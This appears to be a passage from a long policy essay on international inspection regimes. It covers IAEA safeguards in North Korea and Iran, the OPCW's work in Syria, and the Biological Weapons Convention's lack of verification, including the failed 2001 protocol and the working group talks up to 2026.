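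The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

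The agency could hardly have done better at detection, since it caught a discrepancy of perhaps a few kilograms within months of its first inspections. The failure came afterwards, when the Council's members could not agree to pressure North Korea while it still had no proven weapon. The sanctions they imposed after the test have also failed to persuade it to give up its arsenal.

### Iran's growing stock

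According to Wasil and colleagues, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to accept extensive monitoring and limit its programme, including capping enrichment at 3.67 percent, enough for power stations, in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The agency's reports confirmed that Iran at first kept to the limits, but it began to exceed them as American pressure grew.

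By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). At 60 percent, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, similarly warned that it could be enough for ten bombs.

Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 percent generally used in bombs. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60 percent, and only about four more to reach 90 percent.

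Iran built up most of this stock in declared plants while inspectors measured it. The NPT forbids making weapons but does not limit how much uranium a state may enrich, or to what level. Uranium-235 takes hundreds of millions of years to decay, so the stock barely shrinks by itself. The agency could report each increase, but the only agreed limits were those in the 2015 deal, which had lost their force. The consultants had foreseen this difficulty when they argued that lawful ownership of dangerous plants would bring every state close to a bomb.

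### After the bombing

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month under a law its parliament had passed (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). A second war began in February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites.

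Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the attacks, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working. Nobody outside Iran can confirm what happened to the enriched uranium. Diplomats believe the new plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. But the agency told member states in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency aims to detect a loss of this kind of material within a month, but it has not seen the stock for about 17 months.

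In September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against. At the board's next quarterly meeting, in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports their case that the agency has lost track of a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and that Grossi has repeatedly said no technical obstacle now prevents inspectors from returning. Grossi told the meeting that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The agency also holds that Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access.

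Iran says that it was the victim, and its envoy told the same meeting that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet. Iran argued in a letter that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the American president threatened further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also raised the question of confidentiality, since the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran nonetheless said that it was committed to full safeguards once conditions allowed. On 29 November, its nuclear chief again ruled out inspections of sites under threat as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief*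 (2026).

Iran's declared sites have been attacked in two wars, so it is reasonable for Iran to fear, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that any exact location it discloses will become a target. The United States also weakened the Western position by bombing some of the sites it now wants inspectors to enter. But the danger at those sites does not explain why Iran has sent no updated report on its nuclear material, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes.

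The bombing also cannot explain the whole dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates the board's finding of non-compliance to 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks. According to ABC News, the finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate with an older investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the denial of access, which would fit Iran's account better.

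The agency has sought a compromise between the two sides. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it called the situation unprecedented and proposed a gradual return to inspections. Until then, it cannot give even its most basic assurance about Iran, that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material.

### Consent, vetoes and the five recognised arsenals

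Inspectors enter a country only if its government lets them. The agency may request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but if the state refuses, as North Korea did, the agency can only report the refusal. Any further action is up to the Security Council, whose five veto-holding members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

The Council discussed Iran in October 2026, and Grossi appealed again for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto new sanctions. Baruch had tried to solve this problem by abolishing the veto, and the negotiators of the 2015 deal found a way around it. Their deal let a participant restore the old UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block their return. Britain,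 France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. China and Russia dispute that it was lawful, and the sanctions have not brought the inspectors back.

The agency has no power to disarm the five nuclear-weapon states. They choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection and may withdraw material from safeguards, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors check only the items and plants that each government has agreed to submit. The United States and Russia used to inspect each other's arsenals under separate treaties, but Russia stopped allowing these inspections in 2022 and the last of those treaties has expired.

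The safeguards agreement allows even a state without nuclear weapons to take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine, under an arrangement with the agency.

### The review conference of 2026

Members of the NPT meet roughly every five years to review it, and by custom adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed to produce one, as had those of 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies a paragraph on Iran as a main obstacle. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its plants. The conference president never put the text to the members because he could see they would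 not agree.

Iran was one difficulty. Another, Flatoff and Kimball report, was that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version asked them for little more than "constructive dialogue", which annoyed many of the states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the president then sought agreement at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

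The president called a third failure "disastrous". The immediate effects are more limited, because the treaty and the safeguards agreements remain in force whether or not a conference adopts a document. But the failure damages the bargain behind the treaty. If states without weapons conclude that the five nuclear-weapon states will never disarm, they will have less reason to accept tighter inspections, such as those under the Additional Protocol. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that members still support the treaty strongly in words but do little to carry it out. The next conference is not due until 2031.

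### Nine nuclear-armed states

The agency missed Iraq's programme, could not stop North Korea, and has lost track of enough Iranian uranium for about ten bombs. Despite these failures, only nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since acquired reactors, and many could have built a bomb if they had made it a priority. North Korea is the only state that joined the treaty and later acquired one.

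The agency deserves only part of the credit for preventing proliferation. Many states were willing to join partly because they never wanted a bomb. The United States promised to protect allies such as Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons work. Supplier countries also restrict exports of sensitive equipment through groups that the agency does not belong to. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation, but it is hard to say how much inspections contributed compared with the other causes.

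Inspection probably contributes most by making cheating slow and expensive. A government that wants to hide a weapons programme from inspectors has to build a second set of plants, and anyone who discovers one has found a violation. Such a discovery provides part of the "red light" warning that the consultants hoped to get from international ownership. Routine inspections did not find the secret plants in Iraq and Iran, but the safeguards agreements made those plants illegal.

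Inspectors can also reassure other states when a government has disarmed. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The agency then went through years of production records to check that no highly enriched uranium was missing. The figures had uncertainties, as they always do, but the government opened its files and let inspectors visit any site they asked to.

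## The chemical weapons ban and its inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, obliges every member to declare its chemical weapons, destroy them while inspectors watch, and never make more. No member may keep an arsenal, so the convention has no counterpart to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It has 193 members, and the most important states outside it are Egypt, Israel and North Korea. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the convention.

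### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The convention treats any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. It does not rely on a list of banned poisons because chemists can invent new ones and industry uses some of the old ones every day. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The convention also lets police use tear gas on rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare.

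Under this general-purpose definition, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons that the convention does not list. In 2018 someone attacked a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The convention did not list the agent at the time, but using it was still a violation.

Inspectors cannot see what people intend to do with a chemical, so they use three lists, called schedules, to guide where they look. The schedules sort chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

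| | Examples | Peaceful use | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none outside research, medicine and tests of protective gear | A state may hold one tonne in total; no transfers to non-members |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks | Some, mostly in modest amounts | States declare plants above a set size; no trade with non-members since 2000 |
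| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale, for example in making plastics | States declare larger plants; exports to non-members need a certificate of peaceful use |

States must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons ingredients. Inspectors visit a selection of the declared plants, usually with two to five days' notice. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration and may take samples to test for chemicals that should not be there. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they do not try to account for every kilogram of material. There are several thousand declared plants, and the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic, so many plants go years without a visit.

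The trade limits keep ingredients for chemical weapons away from states that accept no inspections. They also give a country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join, much as access to foreign airspace does in aviation.

### Destroying the declared stocks

Eight states together declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, more than 90 percent of which belonged to Russia and the United States. Russia finished destroying its share in September 2017. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

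Destroying the stockpiles took far longer than planned. The convention set a deadline of April 2007 and allowed one extension of up to five years, but Russia and the United States, which had the largest stockpiles, missed the extended deadline too. Russia lacked money and relied partly on foreign aid. In the United States, old munitions leaked or jammed the machinery, and people who lived near the depots opposed plans to burn the chemicals. In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to finish in 1994 for about $1.7 billion, but the final cost was roughly $40 billion. In 2011 the convention's members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the destruction continue under closer reporting rather than treat missing the deadline as a violation. That was probably wise, since both countries were visibly destroying their weapons and a penalty would not have sped them up.

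An old chemical arsenal is close to ideal for this kind of oversight. In the stock equation, the ban on production sets yearly additions to zero, and the owner chooses the decay rate by building destruction plants. Inspectors can count shells, weigh containers and watch each one go into the machinery. Destroyed weapons can't be recovered, so a state that later changes its mind has to start again. Everyone can see from the remaining tonnage how much each owner still has to destroy. Armies had also come to regard the weapons as a burden, which made them much easier to give up than nuclear bombs. Germs suit this method less well because they multiply, so a state could replace a destroyed stock from a vial that no inspector would notice.

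Inspectors can verify the destruction only of the weapons that a state has declared. The Salisbury attack took place less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of a suspected site that another member has not declared. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 elected members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. On paper, the challenge inspection is far stronger than the IAEA's special inspection, which North Korea refused.

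The accused state learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the perimeter, although they can watch the exits sooner. It may also cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms they enter, to protect military or commercial secrets. The two periods can total five days, in which a state could not dismantle a factory but might be able to move a few drums of chemicals.

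No state has requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of violations. An accuser has to say where to look, which can expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state could also present the result as an acquittal, even if it is probably guilty. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a site holds banned weapons, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it is right. The chance of a clean result is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. After a clean result, the chance that the site holds banned weapons would still be 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent.

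States also worry about retaliation, because the accused may demand to see the accuser's own laboratories. They can raise doubts more quietly through bilateral talks or a formal request for clarification. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. The first request for an inspection will seem more hostile the longer states leave the procedure unused.

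The OPCW's director-general told the Council in October 2025 that the Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation, and that only member states can take decisive action on credible allegations of chemical weapons use (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025)).

### Syria joins, and the attacks continue

In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The attack killed roughly 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The United States threatened air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government. Russia, Assad's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan for Syria to join the convention and surrender its chemical weapons, and the Security Council made the plan binding.

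Syria joined on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken all of it out of the country by June 2014, during a war. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other states destroyed everything removed and that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Few disarmament operations have moved so quickly, and this one required a threat of force and the agreement of both the United States and Russia, neither of which the OPCW could supply.

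Syria's declaration was incomplete. Since 2014, inspectors have raised 26 issues about gaps and contradictions in it, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. By May 2026, they had resolved only seven. Meanwhile, Assad's forces continued using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Many of the attacks used chlorine, which Syria could lawfully own for other purposes, and others used sarin, which it had supposedly given up.

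Syria's incomplete declaration still helped investigators, who had kept samples of a sarin ingredient from the stock Syria surrendered. When sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, its impurities matched those in the samples.

### Who may name the attacker

At first the OPCW's fact-finding mission could determine only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who. From 2015 a joint OPCW-United Nations team had the authority to name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council in November 2017.

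No member of the OPCW has a veto. Every member has a vote in its Conference, which seeks consensus first but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. In June 2018 Britain and its allies called a special session, which voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own team to identify attackers in Syria. A state can also ask the OPCW to help identify those behind an attack on its territory. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) shows that members were still debating the organisation's role in attributing attacks elsewhere in November 2025.

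Russia and Syria objected that only the Security Council may assign blame, and that the majority had in effect amended the convention without following its amendment procedure. Supporters replied that the convention already requires the Conference to review compliance and act on violations, which is hard to do without knowing who committed them. The team also has no power to prosecute or punish. I think the treaty's text favors the supporters, but the 82 states in favor were well under half the membership, and a decision that passes because many members abstain carries less political weight.

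They also disputed the evidence. Syria denied ever using chemical weapons, and both governments argued that opponents had staged attacks and that investigators relied on samples from hostile groups. The dispute was sharpest over Douma, where 43 people died in April 2018. Leaked documents showed that some OPCW staff doubted that the chlorine cylinders found there had fallen from the air. An internal inquiry concluded that the two former inspectors at the centre of the affair had lacked access to later evidence. The attribution team examined the staging theory, found nothing to support it, and in 2023 blamed the Syrian air force. The disagreement among staff was real, but the case against Assad's government never depended on Douma alone.

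The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved and to resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. It was the first such penalty for any member, according to Newsday. Syria remained bound by the convention, but losing these rights was a minor penalty for a government that had survived ten years of war.

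China complains that members now call votes too readily. China Daily (2025) quotes a senior Chinese diplomat who blamed "politicization and division" for eroding the tradition of consensus. But under a strict consensus rule, any member can block a decision, so Syria could have blocked its own suspension.

In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Council. Its envoy complained that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats and could change how the convention works (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). The Council needs 28 of its 41 votes to decide a matter of substance, so a bloc of 14 can prevent a decision but needs 14 more votes to pass one.

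### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. The inspectors had information about more than 100 possible chemical weapons sites besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 places, interviewed former weapons experts and received thousands of pages of documents. Buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents, and inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites.

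Some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The match between the bombs strongly supports the investigators' account, since the rebels had no air force, but it does not prove who dropped them.

The search has also shown that undeclared stocks are hard to secure. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the inspectors left the country for several weeks because of threats to their safety.

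Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and on 9 July the Council restored its rights by consensus. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria had not met the condition set in 2021, because 19 of the 26 issues remained open. The Council could restore the rights anyway because the Conference had let it take progress into account, in a decision that was explicitly not to set a precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). The exception was reasonable, because the penalty was meant to put pressure on a government that no longer existed, and its successor was opening the sites. Another suspended state may still cite the case.

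By September inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). Syria had also reported another production facility and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents.

No member can veto the OPCW's decisions, but its largest contributor, the United States, can leave it unable to carry them out by not paying in full. In November 2026 the OPCW lacked about €21 million, a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, mainly because of unpaid US contributions. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that Sabrina Dallafior, the new director-general, told staff that operations would pause in December, and that the destruction work in Syria may have to stop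 as well.

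## The biological weapons ban, which has no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in March 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. Its 189 members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else get them. They also promise to destroy any they hold or turn them to peaceful use. The ban covers disease agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, and toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

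Like the later chemical convention, the BWC defines a weapon by its purpose, so states may keep suitable amounts of dangerous germs for vaccines, research or protection. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report by Richard Guthrie, an analyst who has covered the convention's meetings since 2006, points out that the definition also covers pathogens nobody has yet discovered.

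The negotiators left out inspections partly because they thought the weapons had little military value. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries, since the United States had nuclear weapons and nobody could be sure of controlling a disease. The Soviet Union also opposed inspections on its territory. An early British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the American and Soviet drafts of 1971 left out this provision.

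### Four staff and a complaints procedure

The convention has no counterpart to the OPCW, the inspectorate for chemical weapons. It is supported by a four-person team in the UN's Geneva office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The unit's background paper (2025) describes mostly administrative work, such as organising meetings and collecting states' reports. The convention costs just over $2.1 million a year, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide with figures from 2024. The OPCW's budget is roughly forty times as large.

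| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Just over $2.1 million | €83 million |
| Declarations | Yearly reports, voluntary in practice | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Declared stocks and a selection of industrial plants |
| Standing scientific advice | None | A scientific advisory board |
| If a member suspects another | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultation, or a challenge inspection that the accused cannot refuse |

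Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council in October 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal for an inquiry, with three members against and ten abstaining, so it would have failed even without a veto.

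The UN secretary-general can separately send experts to investigate an alleged attack. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, keeps a roster of these experts and trains them. They can investigate the use of biological weapons but not secret production, the violation that mattered most in the convention's history.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of three states entrusted with the treaty's official texts, was expanding its biological weapons programme while it ratified the ban. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. Many of them assumed that the United States was also violating the treaty. They worked on anthrax, plague and other diseases, including smallpox, which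 the World Health Organization was eradicating at the time.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police confiscated hospital records. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation through the convention's consultation procedure and got the same story. It had no right to send anyone to check, and some Western scientists found the story plausible.

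Proof came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then led a team that interviewed survivors and victims' families to establish where each person had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip a few kilometres long that began at the laboratory, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples from the dead, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. People who eat infected meat fall ill in a different way and would not have been concentrated downwind of the laboratory.

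Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a much larger operation than Western governments had suspected. Those governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept some rooms closed and denied any work on weapons, but the visitors saw enough to conclude that the denials were false. Alibek joined the Soviet team that visited American sites in December 1991. He found no weapons programme there and moved to the United States the following year.

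In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit any non-military biological site, with military sites to follow. Western experts went to Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts went to American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia wanted equal access to Western facilities, while the Western governments thought only Russia had a violation to explain. The Pfizer visits also seem to have made the American drug industry more opposed to foreign inspectors.

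No outside inspector has ever entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in its 1992 report to other members, but its officials later went back to calling the work defensive. The US State Department says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

By the tests set out at the start, the convention did badly on detection. The Soviet programme ran for about 17 years after the convention took effect, and came to light because of an accident and a few individuals. Correction was only partial. Yeltsin banned the programme in April 1992, mostly because of political change in Moscow and private pressure that used the convention as the legal basis for complaint.

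### The protocol that failed in 2001

The other members meanwhile tried to give the convention inspectors. In September 1991 they asked government experts to study whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible. The experts assessed 21 measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications and satellite images to taking samples on site. In 1993 they reported that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help distinguish permitted from prohibited work. A special conference in 1994 accepted this finding and set up a group, open to all members, to negotiate a binding protocol.

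The talks began in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some other sites, such as vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random, though the host state would keep considerable control over what the visitors saw. Members could also request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

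On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text and that further drafting would not change that. He said the visits would be unlikely to expose a cheat, so they would neither deter violations nor justify greater confidence. They could also reveal secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken the export controls that supplier countries use to keep sensitive equipment from suspected weapons programmes. That December it proposed ending the group's mandate, and the convention's review conference was suspended for a year.

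The New York Times reported in September 2001 that the United States had run secret biodefence projects, some of which it had left out of its yearly reports to other members. The government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. But the episode suggests that the United States refused visits partly to protect work that other states might have questioned.

The American refusal ended the talks because the group worked by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so without the consensus rule. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry, but it would have put inspectors in the countries that joined. China, Iran and others had their own objections to the text, and because of the American decision they did not have to say whether they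 would have accepted it.

### Can anyone verify a ban on germs?

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how many kilograms of material a bomb requires, but there is no comparable figure for germs, because a state could regrow a destroyed stock from a tiny sample. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, since the equipment and processes that produce medicines can also serve a weapons programme. Inspectors would often have to judge what a laboratory's owners intended, and the consultants made the same complaint about inspecting atomic plants in 1946. Companies also say that an inspector who sees their strains and production methods could pass them to a competitor.

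Random visits alone would be hard to rely on. Suppose that members declare 1,000 sites, one of which hides weapons work, and that inspectors visit 100 a year. If they had a one-in-five chance of recognising the work when they visited that site, their chance of catching it would be 2 percent a year, or 18 percent over ten years. If 1 percent of innocent sites also looked suspicious, inspectors would raise about one false alarm a year, or about 50 for every real discovery, so a suspicious visit could justify more questions but hardly an accusation.

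Supporters of inspections accept that some cheats would escape detection. They argue that a state which has to declare its best laboratories and admit visitors must do its secret work in worse facilities or falsify records, and that both require more people to stay silent. The Soviet programme operated inside a civilian industry for so long partly because no foreigner had a right to ask what its factories made. Under a protocol, the Soviet government would have had to declare those factories or hide them, and if it had hidden them, Pasechnik's information would have proved a violation even without evidence of weapons.

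Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can succeed. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more supplies for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not explain where the surplus had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents, which it had denied until then. It admitted putting them into weapons only in August, after a senior official defected. But no state would voluntarily accept inspections like those the Security Council imposed on Iraq, and even those took four years to produce the first admission.

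Inspections in Iraq and the 1991 visits to Biopreparat suggest that experts can recognise a large programme if they have good access and a reason to look in a particular place. They would probably miss a small programme inside a legitimate laboratory, or one person acting alone. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. The American objections were therefore a strong criticism of random visits but a weaker argument against all inspections. Investigations on request and compulsory declarations would have been useful even if the random visits had found nothing.

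### The yearly reports

Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly reports called confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws, publication policy and past weapons work. Until about 2020, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit says the record for one year is 113 reports, from about 60 percent of the membership. By 12 September 2025, 108 reports had arrived, and the unit expected the year's total to exceed the record.

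Members face no penalty for failing to submit the reports. Many of the missing reports probably have an innocent explanation, since a small health ministry may lack the staff to fill in the forms. Nobody checks the reports that are submitted, and the Soviet Union submitted them from 1987 onwards without mentioning its weapons programme. Even so, a report commits a government to an account that defectors, journalists or other states can later compare with the facts.

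### The working group and the consensus rule

For two decades after 2001, members met regularly but did not negotiate on verification. Their 2022 review conference revived the subject by creating a working group, with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group's seven topics included verification, scientific advice and help for poorer members. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, later said its main achievement was breaking a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript.

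The group's most concrete proposals are two new mechanisms. One would give members regular scientific advice through a committee of up to 25 experts. The other would organise technical help and run a fund to pay for it, which matters to countries that see peaceful biotechnology as the benefit they get from the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the Brazilian chair circulated that October, also proposes raising the support unit's staff from four to seven. It proposes only another working group on verification, which would consider compulsory declarations, on-site measures and ways to investigate allegations.

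Russia stopped the first serious attempt at agreement. In December 2024 the chair, Frederico Meyer, hoped to have both mechanisms running by the end of 2025. Late on the second-to-last night, Russia argued that the group had to finish all seven topics before members could establish either mechanism (CBW Events, *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations*, 2024). Bencini, whose conference had adopted the disputed wording, disagreed with that reading. The next morning Meyer told delegates that after such a delay the mechanisms would "at best" be "born old". France drafted an appeal for a special conference, which a majority of members could have called, but the conference would probably have faced the same objection.

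The convention's rules allow members to vote, but they never have. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) explains that most governments hesitate because they might be in the minority next time. The OPCW's members took that risk when they voted to create a team to identify attackers and later to suspend Syria. Russia has also used a dispute over the role of observers to limit the BWC's annual meetings of members to little more than setting dates.

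Iran slowed the next round, in December 2025. According to Guthrie, it repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions, and the group reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft. A week before the August 2026 session, Iran and Russia agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including this one.

The United States has raised narrower objections, but on more subjects. In February 2026 it wanted to limit verification to the bans on acquiring and keeping weapons, while many others wanted verification to cover more of the convention, in some cases including the promise of technical help. In August it questioned references to "legally-binding" measures, and it alone resisted accepting money for the new fund from non-members such as the European Union. It also wanted to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that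 China supports.

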